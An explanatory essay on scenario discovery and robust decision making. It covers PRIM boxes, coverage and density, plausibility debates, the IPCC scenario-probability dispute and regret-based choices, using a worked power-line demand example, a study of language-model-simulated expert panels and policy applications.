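Stories have advantages over tables of numbers. In a 2010 paper on scenario discovery, quoted in the university lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025), Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert credit scenarios with capturing decision-makers' imaginations and making inconvenient futures easier to consider. But the lecture adds that people often see the choice of stories as arbitrary or biased. According to Kwakkel and colleagues, traditional approaches also struggle with rare events and with problems involving people who see the world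 very differently.

Suppose the electricity company proposes a line with a capacity of 30. Two of the nine runs exceed that with growth at the best estimate of 0.10, but the four stories leave them out because the planner chose extreme values before looking at any results. Only the last story exceeds 30, so the planner might wrongly conclude that the line will be too small only if growth is unusually fast. The stories do include two slow-growth cases that differ by only 3.5 units and call for much the same line.

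### Working backwards from failure

In scenario discovery, analysts test a proposed policy by running a model under many different conditions. They mark the runs in which the policy fails and look for what those runs have in common. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) traces the method to RAND in the early 2000s. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applies it to water management in California, using statistical analysis of many runs to identify the scenarios most important to the choices at hand. Bryant and Lempert, quoted by ter Horst and colleagues, wanted scenarios that "illuminate key vulnerabilities" in a policy and that decision-makers can use.

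A scenario of this kind is a condition on the model's inputs. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) gives the made-up example of growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4. On a graph of two inputs, such a condition covers a rectangle, and researchers call the region a "box" for any number of inputs.

Two ratios measure how well a box describes the failures:

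coverage = bad runs inside the box / all bad runs

density = bad runs inside the box / all runs inside the box

A box with low coverage misses many of the ways the policy can fail, while one with low density gives false alarms because it includes many runs in which the policy does well. Analysts also want boxes that people can understand. Bryant treats this "interpretability" as falling when there are more boxes or more restricted inputs. These three aims usually conflict, and he knows of no general formula for weighing them, so he recommends giving users several boxes to choose from.

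### How PRIM finds a box

Most analysts find boxes with the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. In scenario discovery it works like this:

1. Mark every run as bad or acceptable.
2. Start with a box that contains all the runs.
3. For each input, work out what the density would be after cutting a thin slice off the low end or the high end of the box.
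4. Make the cut that improves the box most.
5. Repeat until the box contains too few runs or has reached a limit set in advance.
6. Try adding slices back, in case an earlier cut removed too much.
7. Let the analyst choose from the series of boxes that the cuts produced.

If many bad runs remain outside the chosen box, the analyst can set aside the runs inside it and search the rest for a second box.

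The method is called "patient" because each cut removes only a few runs, which limits the damage from an unlucky early cut. R-universe's *Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM)* documents software that lets the user set the size of the cuts, with smaller cuts making the search more patient. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* follows Bryant and Lempert in removing a tenth of the remaining runs at a time. In its example, 89 of the 882 runs are bad. The first search ends with a box of 45 runs, all of them bad (a density of 100 per cent), which contains 51 per cent of all the bad runs (the coverage). If every cut removed exactly a tenth, reaching a box of that size would take about 28 cuts.

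That box restricts six inputs, which is a lot for a board to remember, and it misses almost half the failures. An analyst might prefer a box from an earlier step, which has higher coverage but a few false alarms. TMIP-EMAT, a software package for transport planners, likewise offers a series of boxes and plots their coverage against their density.

### A power line for 30 units

The nine runs of the demand model are few enough to search by hand. The proposed line fails if demand in year 40 is above 30, as it is in four runs (35.5, 49.3, 73.2 and 175.7). Each input has only three values, so even the narrowest range of one input covers a whole row or column of the results.

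Cutting off the three runs with the slowest growth raises the density from 44 to 67 per cent. Cutting off the three with the fastest growth would lower it to 33 per cent. Cutting off the lowest ceiling would do just as well as cutting off the slowest growth, so the order of these two cuts is arbitrary. Here growth comes first:

| Box | Runs inside | Bad runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
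| All nine runs | 9 | 4 | 100% | 44% |
| r at least 0.10 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 67% |
| r at least 0.10 and K at least 100 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| r at least 0.14 and K at least 100 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |

The third box is the best because a further cut loses half the failures and gains nothing. The planner can now tell the board that the line will be too small if growth is at least as fast as the best estimate and the ceiling is at least five times its best estimate. Engineers can then investigate what could raise the ceiling from 20 to 100.

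The definition of failure determines which scenario the search finds. The company may also worry about a line that stands more than half idle, with demand below 15. Four runs fail by this test, and no single box describes them perfectly:

| Condition | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| r at most 0.10 | 100% | 67% |
| r at most 0.06 | 75% | 100% |
| r at most 0.06, or r at most 0.10 with K at most 20 | 100% | 100% |

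The last condition needs two boxes. Whether the extra precision justifies a more complicated message depends on the audience. A board might do better with the simple statement that slow growth leaves the line half idle, even though this misses the run that reaches 14.8.

It would be a mistake to tell the board that the line has a four in nine chance of being too small, because the share of bad runs depends on the sampling, as in the influenza study, and nobody has argued that the nine combinations are equally likely. Adding a growth rate of 0.08 would produce three more runs, none above 30, and lower the share of failures to four in twelve. Sampling evenly from the same ranges, with growth between 0.06 and 0.14 and ceilings between 20 and 500, would raise it to about 60 per cent.

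Hofmann makes the same criticism of military studies that calculate statistics from plausible runs. He writes that equal weights "can hardly be justified" and that people then treat the results as hard facts. He adds that analysts can adjust a simulation's parameters to move the statistics in the direction they prefer. Whether scenarios should be given probabilities from a better source is a separate dispute.

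Coverage also depends on the sample. In the even sample, the box with a growth rate r of at least 0.10 and a ceiling K of at least 100 would still have a density of 100 per cent, but its coverage would drop to about 69 per cent. For example, it would miss a run with r of 0.14 and K of 50, in which demand reaches 42.

### What a box leaves out

The box misses such runs because it has straight sides, while the line between success and failure in the demand model is a curve. At a growth rate of 0.14, any ceiling above about 34 pushes demand over 30. At 0.10 the ceiling has to be above 65, and at 0.09 it has to be above 162.

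Researchers have tried to improve on boxes with a variant called PCA-PRIM, which first rotates the inputs so that a slanted region lines up with the sides of a box. The resulting conditions are harder to explain because they combine several inputs. Another method, CART, repeatedly splits the runs in two. It requires less help from the analyst, but its results are also harder to interpret because it typically makes many splits.

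ter Horst and colleagues tested methods on artificial shapes, for which they knew the right answer in advance. They compared PRIM and CART with a newer method, HHCART(D), which can make slanted splits, and found that it did not outperform them. Most earlier comparisons had used test cases made for the occasion, sometimes with a particular algorithm in mind. Auping (2018), in *Modelling Uncertainty*, a dissertation from Delft, is more critical and judges that PRIM does not work properly for non-linear models, in which effects are out of proportion to their causes. He suggests searching for conditions on quantities inside the model instead of on its uncertain inputs.

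Testing only the final year can also hide failures. In one of the runs with a rival technology, demand climbs to 31.1 in year 25 and then falls to 14.4 by year 40. The 30-unit line would pass a test of year 40, although it was overloaded when the rival arrived. In a study of future copper supply, Kwakkel and colleagues extended scenario discovery to whole courses of events. Auping, who worked on that study, reports that earlier applications had used only the end values of runs.

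Good scores on coverage and density do not show that a scenario helps anyone decide. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) used two experiments and interviews with decision-makers to test how people responded to scenarios from this method (*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*). In the experiments, users preferred greater accuracy. This gives some support for choosing boxes by their scores, but evidence that the scenarios improved decisions would be stronger.

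### What makes a scenario plausible

An algorithm can find the conditions for failure in a model, but it cannot tell whether those conditions could occur in the world. The planner still has to ask whether a ceiling of 100 is plausible. Hofmann defines the word more carefully than most. He applies it to a simulation run that experts have examined as a possible future, and not to the model or its assumptions. A run is plausible in his sense if five things are true:

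1. Experts believe in it to some degree because of their experience, but cannot turn that belief into consistent, precise probabilities.
2. No undeniable facts or conclusive logic support the belief.
3. No evidence currently refutes the run.
4. Believing in it does not exclude believing in other runs that contradict it.
5. Experts can call some runs more likely than others, but there may be pairs that they cannot rank.

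An engineer could find demands of 15 and 73 in year 40 both plausible, although at most one can happen. The same engineer might consider 73 more likely than 176 but not know whether 7 is more likely than 73. Hofmann compares a plausible run to an unproven hypothesis.

Experts can misjudge plausibility in three ways. They may overlook a future they would accept if someone described it, reject a possible future even after considering it, or accept an impossible one. Hofmann stresses that nobody can know all possible futures, so nobody can count these errors in advance.

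Simulation is most useful for finding plausible futures that planners have overlooked, because recognising such a future is easier than inventing one. The planner's staff might never have imagined a line that fills up and then empties, but they would easily believe it after seeing the simulation run that included the rival technology.

A model can sometimes also rule out a future, by a version of Hodges' a fortiori argument. Suppose officers expect a column of vehicles to arrive by dawn. If it arrives late even in a simulation that assumes good roads and no enemy, they have reason to abandon that expectation.

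Futures that experts wrongly reject are the hardest to recover, because the experts have to change their minds about what is possible on the basis of a model run. Auping gives an example from a study of how American shale oil and gas might affect the stability of countries that depend on oil and gas exports. Most of the people he presented it to had not considered falling oil prices plausible until they saw the analysis. This is a researcher's account of his own audience, but it shows why expert opinion alone is a poor way to filter scenarios.

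### Objections to relying on plausibility

Bruce Edmonds, who builds social simulations, has argued that models cannot advance social science if their assumptions rest only on "surface plausibility" (quoted in Hofmann). In *Bruce's Modelling Gripes, No. 3*, Edmonds (2017) explains how such models mislead in the case of agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. Their output is usually more suggestive than the evidence behind the models warrants, and the models are so flexible that a modeller can easily fit one to a single line of data. Edmonds calls a comparison with one such line "thin" validation.

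He recommends "fat" validation, in which modellers check many aspects of a model at once, such as individual behaviour, the networks people form and the totals over time. A paper that checks its model only for plausibility may be interesting, but he thinks readers should not draw firm conclusions from it about the observed world. By this standard, we can learn nothing reliable about the future from most long-range scenarios, because the data for fat validation do not exist yet.

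Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture and believe, but less likely to come true. Suppose a story contains five developments, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and every added detail lowers this figure. People who judge a detailed story more likely than a less detailed version of it commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

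Hofmann describes something similar in military staffs. When officers have time to work out a plan in great detail, some begin to believe that events will follow it, although commanders have to change nearly all plans as soon as the action starts. He recommends showing these officers other plausible courses of events.

Boxes are less prone to this problem than stories. The condition that r is at least 0.10 and K at least 100 covers a wide range of futures without specifying how they come about. But a board will probably want to know how they could come about, and an analyst who answers with a detailed story reintroduces the problem.

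The most serious objection for this kind of study is that a plausibility filter may remove the surprises that people most need to consider. Experts judge new runs by their experience, which is a poor guide to unprecedented events. If they also revise their views after seeing runs from a faulty model, they may end up further from the truth. Hofmann concedes that this can happen and that nobody can guarantee that it won't.

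### What defenders reply

Hofmann largely accepts Edmonds' criticism for science but thinks decisions call for a different standard. Scientists can wait for better evidence, but a commander or a power company has to choose by a certain date with the knowledge available. If they refused to use plausible scenarios, they would have only unaided opinion, which is no better tested.

He also argues that a simulation adds to that opinion because the people who built it are usually not the commander's advisers. It can therefore contain the knowledge of engineers, meteorologists and weapons specialists whom the staff could not otherwise consult. He recommends using the runs mainly to find weak points in a plan, which requires less confidence in the model than confirming that the plan will work.

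The argument from independence is good when staff use an old model that other people built, but much weaker when modellers develop a model with the officials who will use it. Edmonds warns that this practice can leave everyone who might have criticised the model committed to it.

Scenario discovery partly addresses the worry about lost surprises, because analysts can look for harmful outcomes first and judge their plausibility afterwards. In the demand model, an expert who thinks a ceiling of 100 is absurd would have to explain what keeps demand below it. If the explanation is a physical limit, the planner can drop the scenario. If the explanation is only that no appliance has ever spread so widely, the planner would do better to keep the scenario, since a line that is far too small would be expensive. This does not help with futures that no run produced.

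### A language model in place of experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive to convene, and a few dominant members can decide the outcome. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) instead used a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to generate the discussions of several imaginary panels about Germany's energy transition up to 2050.

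They used Cross-Impact Balance, in which a panel chooses the factors that matter and gives each a few possible states, such as slow, medium and fast for the pace of building permits. The panel then scores how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another, here from −3 to +3. If high public acceptance adds 2 to fast permits and scarce finance subtracts 1, fast permits score 1. A scenario is consistent when every factor is in its highest-scoring state. Otherwise, a program changes the states step by step until they settle or begin to repeat.

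A panel of five simulated specialists produced 15 factors with three states each, which allow more than 14 million combinations. Ross and Ross ran the resulting model 10,000 times with random disturbances. Ten simulated stakeholders, including one for industry and one for civil society, then narrowed the results to four pathways and finally to one. In the chosen pathway, Germany moves towards net-zero emissions using little hydrogen, and climate policy tightens only in 2045.

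Before the stakeholders compared pathways, a plausibility screen removed those in which progress reversed, change was rapid and concentrated near the end, or conditions shifted abruptly without a credible explanation. The instructions also favoured pathways that reach net zero by 2050, so the panel could choose a high-emissions future only if it justified an exception. Such a procedure can produce a coherent plan, but it is badly suited to finding out how the transition might fail. Ross and Ross did have a later panel prepare a few extreme cases for 2050 to use as bounds in other models.

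The study shows that a language model can carry out the whole process and leave a record of it, in this case more than 250,000 words of transcripts. Ross and Ross do not report a comparison with human experts, so the study is not evidence that the scores match what a real panel would have given. Five specialists simulated by one model may also share the same mistakes. They argue in the transcripts because they were instructed to be critical, not because they have independent knowledge. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which might help if those models make different errors.

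### Sudden shocks and rare outcomes

Andrew Ross, one of the two researchers, then used the same scores to study disruption. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, objects to the common practice of showing possible futures as a single band around a central line, because readers cannot tell whether a sudden event, a different storyline or doubt about the model has made the band wide. He set up four types of run, with 500 runs for each:

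- a stronger disturbance in one period, 2030;
- three alternative storylines, each with its own table of influences and its own level of disturbance;
- an uncertain table of influences, with scores drawn at random around the panel's estimates;
- ordinary random disturbances only.

High emissions in the final period occurred in 14 of the 500 runs with an uncertain table (2.8 per cent) and in few or none of the runs of other types. The one-off shock in 2030 did not make high emissions common, even though the factors in those runs were out of balance in 43 per cent of periods on average. Ross attributes this imbalance partly to a limit he set on how many times the program could update the factors in each period.

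The result suggests that an analyst who trusted the panel's best estimates would rarely have seen a high-emissions future. But Ross warns that 2.8 per cent is not a validated probability. All the runs started from the same state, and the central table pulled them strongly towards net zero. In the runs with an uncertain table, he let the spread of the scores double in the second period and triple in the third, so a more gradual increase might have produced fewer high-emissions cases. These runs also included random shocks, so the difference between the types of run does not isolate the effect of uncertainty about the table.

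Drawing the scores at random can reveal outcomes that the panel's best estimates miss, but only outcomes that can arise from the factors the panel listed. Ross leaves the problem of missing factors to later work and suggests looking for them through workshops, systematic scanning for new developments, or scenario discovery on other models.

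## Whether decisions need probabilities for scenarios

A board that receives four scenarios for a power line will probably ask how likely each is. Some researchers think analysts must answer, because nobody can weigh a large loss against a small saving without some idea of the chance of each. Others think analysts often cannot give an honest answer, and that the board can choose a good plan without knowing the probabilities. The best-known version of this dispute concerns the emissions scenarios of the IPCC.

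### Emissions scenarios without likelihoods

In 2000 the IPCC published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, whose writers used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions to produce 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) summarises the writers' position that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios and that the full range was the best description of the uncertainty. In 2001 the IPCC's main report projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius between 1990 and 2100, but gave no likelihood for any part of that range.

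Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in a 2001 commentary in *Nature* that officials need probabilities as well as consequences, because risk is usually understood as the product of the two. An official deciding how much to spend on avoiding five degrees of warming would want to know whether the chance of it was one in three or one in three hundred. Schneider warned that if the experts did not give probabilities, readers would supply their own, and most readers know less about the subject.

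That summer, the climate scientists Wigley and Raper (2001) supplied their own probabilities for emissions, which they needed to calculate a probability distribution for future warming. They quoted the IPCC's statement that there was no "best-guess" scenario, then assumed that all 35 scenarios they used were equally likely. They concluded that, without climate policies, there was a 90 per cent chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9 degrees. Yet the special report had cautioned that statistics calculated across its scenarios did not represent how likely the scenarios were to occur.

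### The case for stating a probability

By probabilities, Schneider's side meant subjective ones, which are degrees of belief based partly on evidence and partly on opinion, rather than counts of how often each outcome had happened before. The IPCC's *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities*, a passage from its 2001 report, explains that the only direct test of a climate forecast is to run the experiment on the real Earth. Scientists therefore use substitutes, such as simulations of volcanic eruptions and past climates, which can give them high confidence that, for example, a runaway greenhouse effect is very unlikely. That judgement is still subjective, but stating it as a number lets other people use it and argue with it.

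Granger Morgan and David Keith made a different case for probabilities in a 2008 article in *Climatic Change*. They argued that energy projections had been systematically overconfident and that detailed storylines made this worse, partly because of the conjunction fallacy and partly because a vivid story makes it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. People who have read a few such stories may therefore mistake a small part of the range of possibilities for the whole.

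In the demand model, for example, demand of 36 in year 40 can come from a growth rate of 0.10 and a ceiling of 100, or from a growth rate of 0.14 and a ceiling of 41, where demand grows much faster but levels off sooner. A board that has heard only the first explanation may dismiss the figure of 36 as soon as someone questions the ceiling of 100.

Morgan and Keith also pointed out that any exact sequence of events has almost no chance of happening. It makes little sense to ask for the probability of the run that reaches 35.5, but an expert can estimate how likely demand is to fall between 30 and 50. They wanted analysts to give ranges with probabilities for the quantities a particular user needs, instead of general-purpose stories.

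Morgan's *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* lists reasons emissions become harder to predict further ahead, including changes in world politics, the uses of energy and the cost of technology. Both sides could accept this list; they disagree about whether it is a reason to give a very wide probability distribution or to give none.

### Choices that people have not yet made

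Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the special report, replied to Schneider in July 2001 with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They called for research into all the potential outcomes instead of guesses about which was most likely. In their view, the probabilities that natural scientists use come from repeated experiments, and nobody can repeat the history of a society. Future emissions depend on what people decide about children, technology and laws, and people may make some of those decisions in response to the scenarios themselves.

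Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, is a physical quantity that has a value now, although nobody knows it exactly, and data can help to estimate it. Lempert and colleagues describe a 2001 study that estimated a probability distribution for it by comparing a simple climate model with temperatures since 1856. The distribution was much wider than the IPCC's range. They find this method less convincing for population, income and technology, because these influence one another and the relationships between them may change. A distribution fitted to twentieth-century data may be a poor guide to the twenty-first century, just as one fitted to nineteenth-century data would have been to the twentieth.

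This argument is strong against anyone who claims to have measured the probability of a scenario, but weaker against Schneider, who was asking for degrees of belief. People often hold such beliefs about human choices, for example when they bet on an election. An expert who has studied energy for thirty years can reasonably consider one emissions path much less likely than another, and it would be odd to keep that judgment from officials.

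Lempert and colleagues have a better argument, about how officials use probabilities once they are published. In 2004 some IPCC contributors wanted the next report to give probability distributions that represented the consensus of scientists. Lempert and colleagues argue that officials will find such a distribution most credible when it suits their own values and priorities, so publishing one may not settle anything. Officials may also forget that the distribution summarises opinions and treat it as a fact about the world. Lempert and colleagues call this mistake the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", a term from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. If the experts are overconfident, a policy that relies on their distribution may prepare for too narrow a range of futures.

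By 2020 some climate researchers were asking for more realistic emissions scenarios with probabilities attached. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) rejected this approach as a foundation for assessing climate risk.

### Choosing a power line by regret

Opponents of scenario probabilities still have to explain how to choose a plan without them. One method uses regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out in a given future than the best available plan for that future.

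Suppose the analysts keep three runs of the demand model, those with a ceiling of 100. In year 40 demand is 10, 36 or 73, depending on the growth rate. The company can build a line with a capacity of 10, 40 or 75. Each unit built costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 2. A line of 40 therefore costs 40 if demand is 36, but if demand is 73 it leaves 33 units unmet and the total is 40 + 66 = 106. The full set of costs is:

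| Capacity | Demand of 10 | Demand of 36 | Demand of 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 62 | 136 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 106 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The lowest cost in each column is 10, 40 and 75. Subtracting it from the other figures in the column gives the regrets:

| Capacity | Demand of 10 | Demand of 36 | Demand of 73 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 22 | 61 | 61 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 31 | 31 |
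| 75 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

The middle line is the most robust by this measure, because in any of the three futures it leaves the company at most 31 worse off than the best choice for that future would have. The measure doesn't require estimates of how likely each future is.

Other rules for choosing without probabilities can give a different answer. A cautious board might want the lowest cost in the worst case. The worst costs are 136, 106 and 75, so it would build the largest line. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* suggests that many kinds of robustness analysis exist because robustness is a normative idea. Whether to minimise the worst cost or the worst regret depends on what the board cares about, and more data about electricity would not settle it.

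Sometimes the rules agree. The economist Rick van der Ploeg (2017) gives an example in which the world either taxes carbon or does not, and either mainstream climate science or its deniers are right. The figures are benefits, as percentages of world output in 2015:

| | Tax carbon | Don't tax carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Science is right | 17 | 0 |
| Deniers are right | 34 | 41 |

The tax has the better worst case, with a benefit of 17 compared with 0 without it. It also has the smaller maximum regret, because taxing unnecessarily loses 7, while failing to tax when the science is right loses 17. If π is the probability that the deniers are right, the tax has the higher expected benefit when 17(1 − π) + 34π is greater than 41π, which is true when π is below about 70 per cent. A government can use this result without knowing π precisely, as long as it is confident that π is below 70 per cent. But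 the conclusion depends on the four benefits, which come from economic models.

### How the list of futures replaces probabilities

The regret calculation avoids probabilities only after somebody has decided which futures to include. If the board keeps only the future with demand of 73, the three regrets are 61, 31 and 0, so the calculation favors the largest line. By dropping the other two futures as implausible, the board has in effect given them a probability of zero.

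Adding a future can also change the answer. The most extreme of the nine runs reached 176. If the analysts include it and add a line of 180 as an option, the greatest regrets become 162 for the line of 10, 132 for the line of 40, 97 for the line of 75 and 170 for the line of 180, so the line of 75 is now the best choice. The decision may therefore depend on whether one run with fast growth and a very high ceiling counts as plausible, and calling it implausible is a judgment about how likely it is.

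Regret has the advantage of being less sensitive than equal weights to how many stories people write about similar futures. With the three original futures weighted equally, the average costs are 69 for the small line, 62 for the middle one and 75 for the large one. If the analysts list the slow future twice, because two different stories lead to it, it gets half of the total weight. The averages become 54.5, 56.5 and 75, so the small line now has the lowest. The greatest regrets stay the same, because the new story adds no new level of demand. However, the regret method is very sensitive to which extremes the analysts accept.

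Analysts can also introduce probabilities at the end of the analysis. In the original table, the middle line is cheapest on average whenever the chance of demand being 73 is below 53 per cent and the chance of its being 10 is below 42 per cent. Engineers who disagree about the exact probabilities may all agree that they fall within these limits. If some of them do not, the board knows which disagreement could change its choice.

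Lempert and colleagues distinguish between probabilities as factual statements, such as that a climate sensitivity of 4.5 degrees is less likely than one of 2.5, and probabilities as a way to summarise results, which they allow. For example, an analysis might find that policy A beats policy B under any distribution that puts more weight on sensitivities above 3.5 degrees than below. A person can accept this finding without accepting any particular distribution. This partly answers Schneider's complaint, because although readers still supply their own odds, they can see which odds would change the decision.

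### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method built on this idea, developed mainly at RAND from Bankes' exploratory modelling. Analysts start with a proposed plan and run it through many plausible futures. They use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which the plan does badly, change it to deal with those conditions and test it again. They then show the people responsible what each version gives up in some futures to do better in others.

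Lempert and colleagues call the usual approach "predict-then-act" because it begins with probabilities for the future and then ranks policies by their expected value. Their own approach, "assess-risk-of-policy", begins with the policies. Both may use the same thousands of randomly chosen model runs. In predict-then-act, analysts report how the results are distributed, such as the probability of each level of warming in 2100. In assess-risk-of-policy, they describe the runs where a policy did badly, so that people can look for a cheap way to hedge against those cases.

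*A New Decision Science for Complex Systems* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a change from "agree on assumptions" to "agree on decisions". An engineer who expects fast growth and a customer group that expects slow growth might never agree on the odds, but they could still both support the middle line, because neither would suffer a very large loss if the other turned out to be right.

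The method often leads to adaptive plans, which change as people learn more. Suppose the company can build a line of 10 now, pay 5 extra for foundations that would support a larger one, and add capacity later at 1.2 per unit. If it adds just enough in time, the total cost is 15, 46.2 or 90.6 in the three futures, and the greatest regret is about 16, half that of the middle line. The company would have to recognise the growth early enough, which is possible in this example because demand reaches 2.4, 4.3 or 7.6 by year 15, depending on the growth rate. It would be much harder if the futures differed only in their ceilings, since the demand curves would look nearly the same for the first fifteen years.

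Lempert and colleagues concede that the method is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, because people have to decide openly which futures they will remain vulnerable to. Analysts also choose the models, input ranges and policies to test, and their sense of what is politically possible may affect all of these choices. Lempert and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for neglected models, inputs or policies that would make a supposedly robust plan fail.

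The essay also accepts that predict-then-act is probably better when science can define the limits of a problem rigorously, or when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. For example, a company that insures thousands of similar houses has good data on fires and should use them.

The list of policies can also be too short. Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, object that robust decision making tests only a limited set of candidate strategies, so analysts may rule out the best combination of choices before they begin. For example, a maker of electric cars must choose battery types, suppliers, transport routes and stocks, and each choice affects the value of the others. Kozlova and colleagues propose sampling combinations of choices along with the uncertain inputs. To compare every combination, they recommend at least 100 × S × (d + 1) runs,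 where S is the number of allowed combinations and d the number of uncertainties. A planner with three line sizes, four possible building dates and two uncertain inputs would need at least 3,600 runs.

Even this approach still has the problem of weights. Where no probabilities are available, Kozlova and colleagues sample the uncertain inputs evenly across their ranges as a neutral starting point. Any average from such a sample depends on the choice to sample evenly, as the share of catastrophic runs did in the influenza study.

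### A study of carbon taxes and subsidies

*A New Decision Sciences for Complex Systems* (Lempert, 2002) demonstrates the method on climate policy. The example comes from *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), which examines whether governments should subsidise new low-emission technologies as well as taxing carbon. Standard economic theory favours the tax alone unless markets fail in some way, for example when early buyers of a technology make it cheaper for everyone else and show how well it works, but are not paid for these benefits.

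The model contains many producers, or agents, in two regions, the rich countries of the OECD and the rest of the world. Each agent chooses among energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions and then decides how much energy to use. Agents differ in how they weigh cost against performance, how much they dislike risk and what they expect from new technologies. They learn how well a technology performs by using it or by asking other, randomly chosen agents. Economic growth slows when energy gets more expensive and when carbon dioxide builds up in the air.

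A technology's cost falls as more agents adopt it, according to the equation

C(t) = C(0) N(t)^(−β)

where C(0) is the cost of the first unit, N(t) is the number of units adopted so far and β measures how quickly costs fall. If β is 0.1, each doubling of N reduces the cost by about 7 per cent. If it is 0.6, each doubling reduces the cost by about 34 per cent.

Robalino and Lempert looked for varied sets of inputs that fitted the past, rather than the single best value for each input. They required the model to reproduce the existing market shares of energy technologies, existing emissions and the historical range of speeds at which technologies had spread. A search program found 1,611 sets that met these conditions. Like the two growth curves, they all fitted the past but diverged afterwards, with emissions during the following century ranging from about 1 to more than 30 billion tonnes a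 year.

The researchers compared three policies, each with rules for changing course:

- A tax alone, which starts at $100 a tonne and rises by 5 per cent a year. It returns to $100 if the economy shrinks, and the government also adjusts it if it costs more than the damage from the emissions.
- A subsidy alone, which pays 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends for good once the technology has half the market, or if it has less than a fifth after 15 years.
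- Both together.

They measured success by the value of world output from 1995 to 2045, with later years discounted. A policy's regret in a given future was the expected difference between its result and the result of the best policy for that future.

They used the 1,611 futures mainly to find which inputs most affected the spread of low-emission technology. The top four were how fast costs fall, how much agents learn from one another, how much their preferences differ and how strongly they dislike risk. The comparison of policies used a grid of these four inputs and the damage from climate change, with all other inputs at their average values.

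The tax alone did best when agents had similar preferences, learned little from one another and gained little from falling costs. Otherwise, combining the tax with a subsidy usually did better, and the subsidy alone was never a good response. Differences in preferences matter because they mean some agents already lean towards the new technology. A subsidy persuades many of them to buy early, which makes the technology cheaper and better known for everyone. A tax raises costs even for agents who strongly prefer the old technology. Both low and high levels of risk aversion favoured the combination, while moderate levels favoured the tax.

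Robalino and Lempert then calculated how likely the benefits to others from early adoption had to be to justify each choice. Policymakers should prefer the combination if they saw at least about a one in three chance that these benefits were important. Robalino and Lempert argued that this was a modest requirement, because a β of 0.1 could be enough if agents differed and disliked risk, and the value estimated for gas turbines was six times as high.

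These odds depend on more assumptions than they appear to. To calculate them, the researchers varied the weight on a world where early adoption has no important benefits, and divided the remaining weight equally among five worlds with increasingly large benefits. A reader who thought only small benefits were likely would have to change those five weights, and might need higher odds before choosing the subsidy.

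Finally, the researchers tried to refute their result. They used a program to search about 5,000 further sets of inputs for cases in which the tax alone beat the combination. Apart from the cases already known, it found them only when agents did not learn from one another, when they learned a little but had identical preferences, or when energy costs had no effect on growth. In some other cases, outcomes varied too much by chance for the researchers to tell which policy did better. The search is good evidence that they described their model fairly, but it does not show that the model is accurate about the world.

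Robalino and Lempert acknowledge that their models and data are very crude. Companies in the model learn about technology by asking randomly chosen strangers, which real companies do not do. All 1,611 futures share this rule, so Hodges' objection to varying only the parameters applies. The researchers also had no data to set the speed of learning. The study gives a reason to investigate how buyers learn about new technology and a reasonable case for trying subsidies alongside a tax, but it cannot show how large the subsidies should be.

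The rules also assume that governments will keep to a policy for decades. A later study by some of the same researchers, which Lempert and colleagues describe in the 2015 presentation, modelled how companies and governments influence one another over time. It compared nine ways to price carbon in 6,000 futures, running each combination 50 times. In some of these futures, giving the revenue from high emitters to low emitters made carbon intensity fall about one percentage point a year faster over decades, partly because it created companies with an interest in keeping the policy. In other futures the choice made little difference.

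### Use in water and coastal planning

The largest application that Lempert and colleagues describe in their 2015 account concerns the Colorado River, which supplies seven American states. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages dams in the western United States, wanted to compare water supply and demand over the next fifty years. The analysts combined 1,000 climate projections with several demand projections and different assumptions about how future managers would behave, producing 24,000 futures. They judged each strategy by 26 measures, including water supply, energy, recreation and the state of the environment.

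The analysts found that two conditions largely explained when the existing plan for managing the river failed: the average flow over fifty years and the flow in the driest eight-year period. This let people discuss two conditions instead of 24,000 futures. The analysts also considered hundreds of possible actions and suggested adaptive strategies, which specify what to do immediately, what to monitor and what to do if conditions get worse. Officials and other interested groups discussed the results in dozens of workshops over two years.

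This is good evidence that a large public agency can use the method and that people with conflicting interests will work through its results. It is much weaker evidence that the agency made better decisions, because no similar group planned for the same river using ordinary forecasts. The account also comes from the researchers who developed the method.

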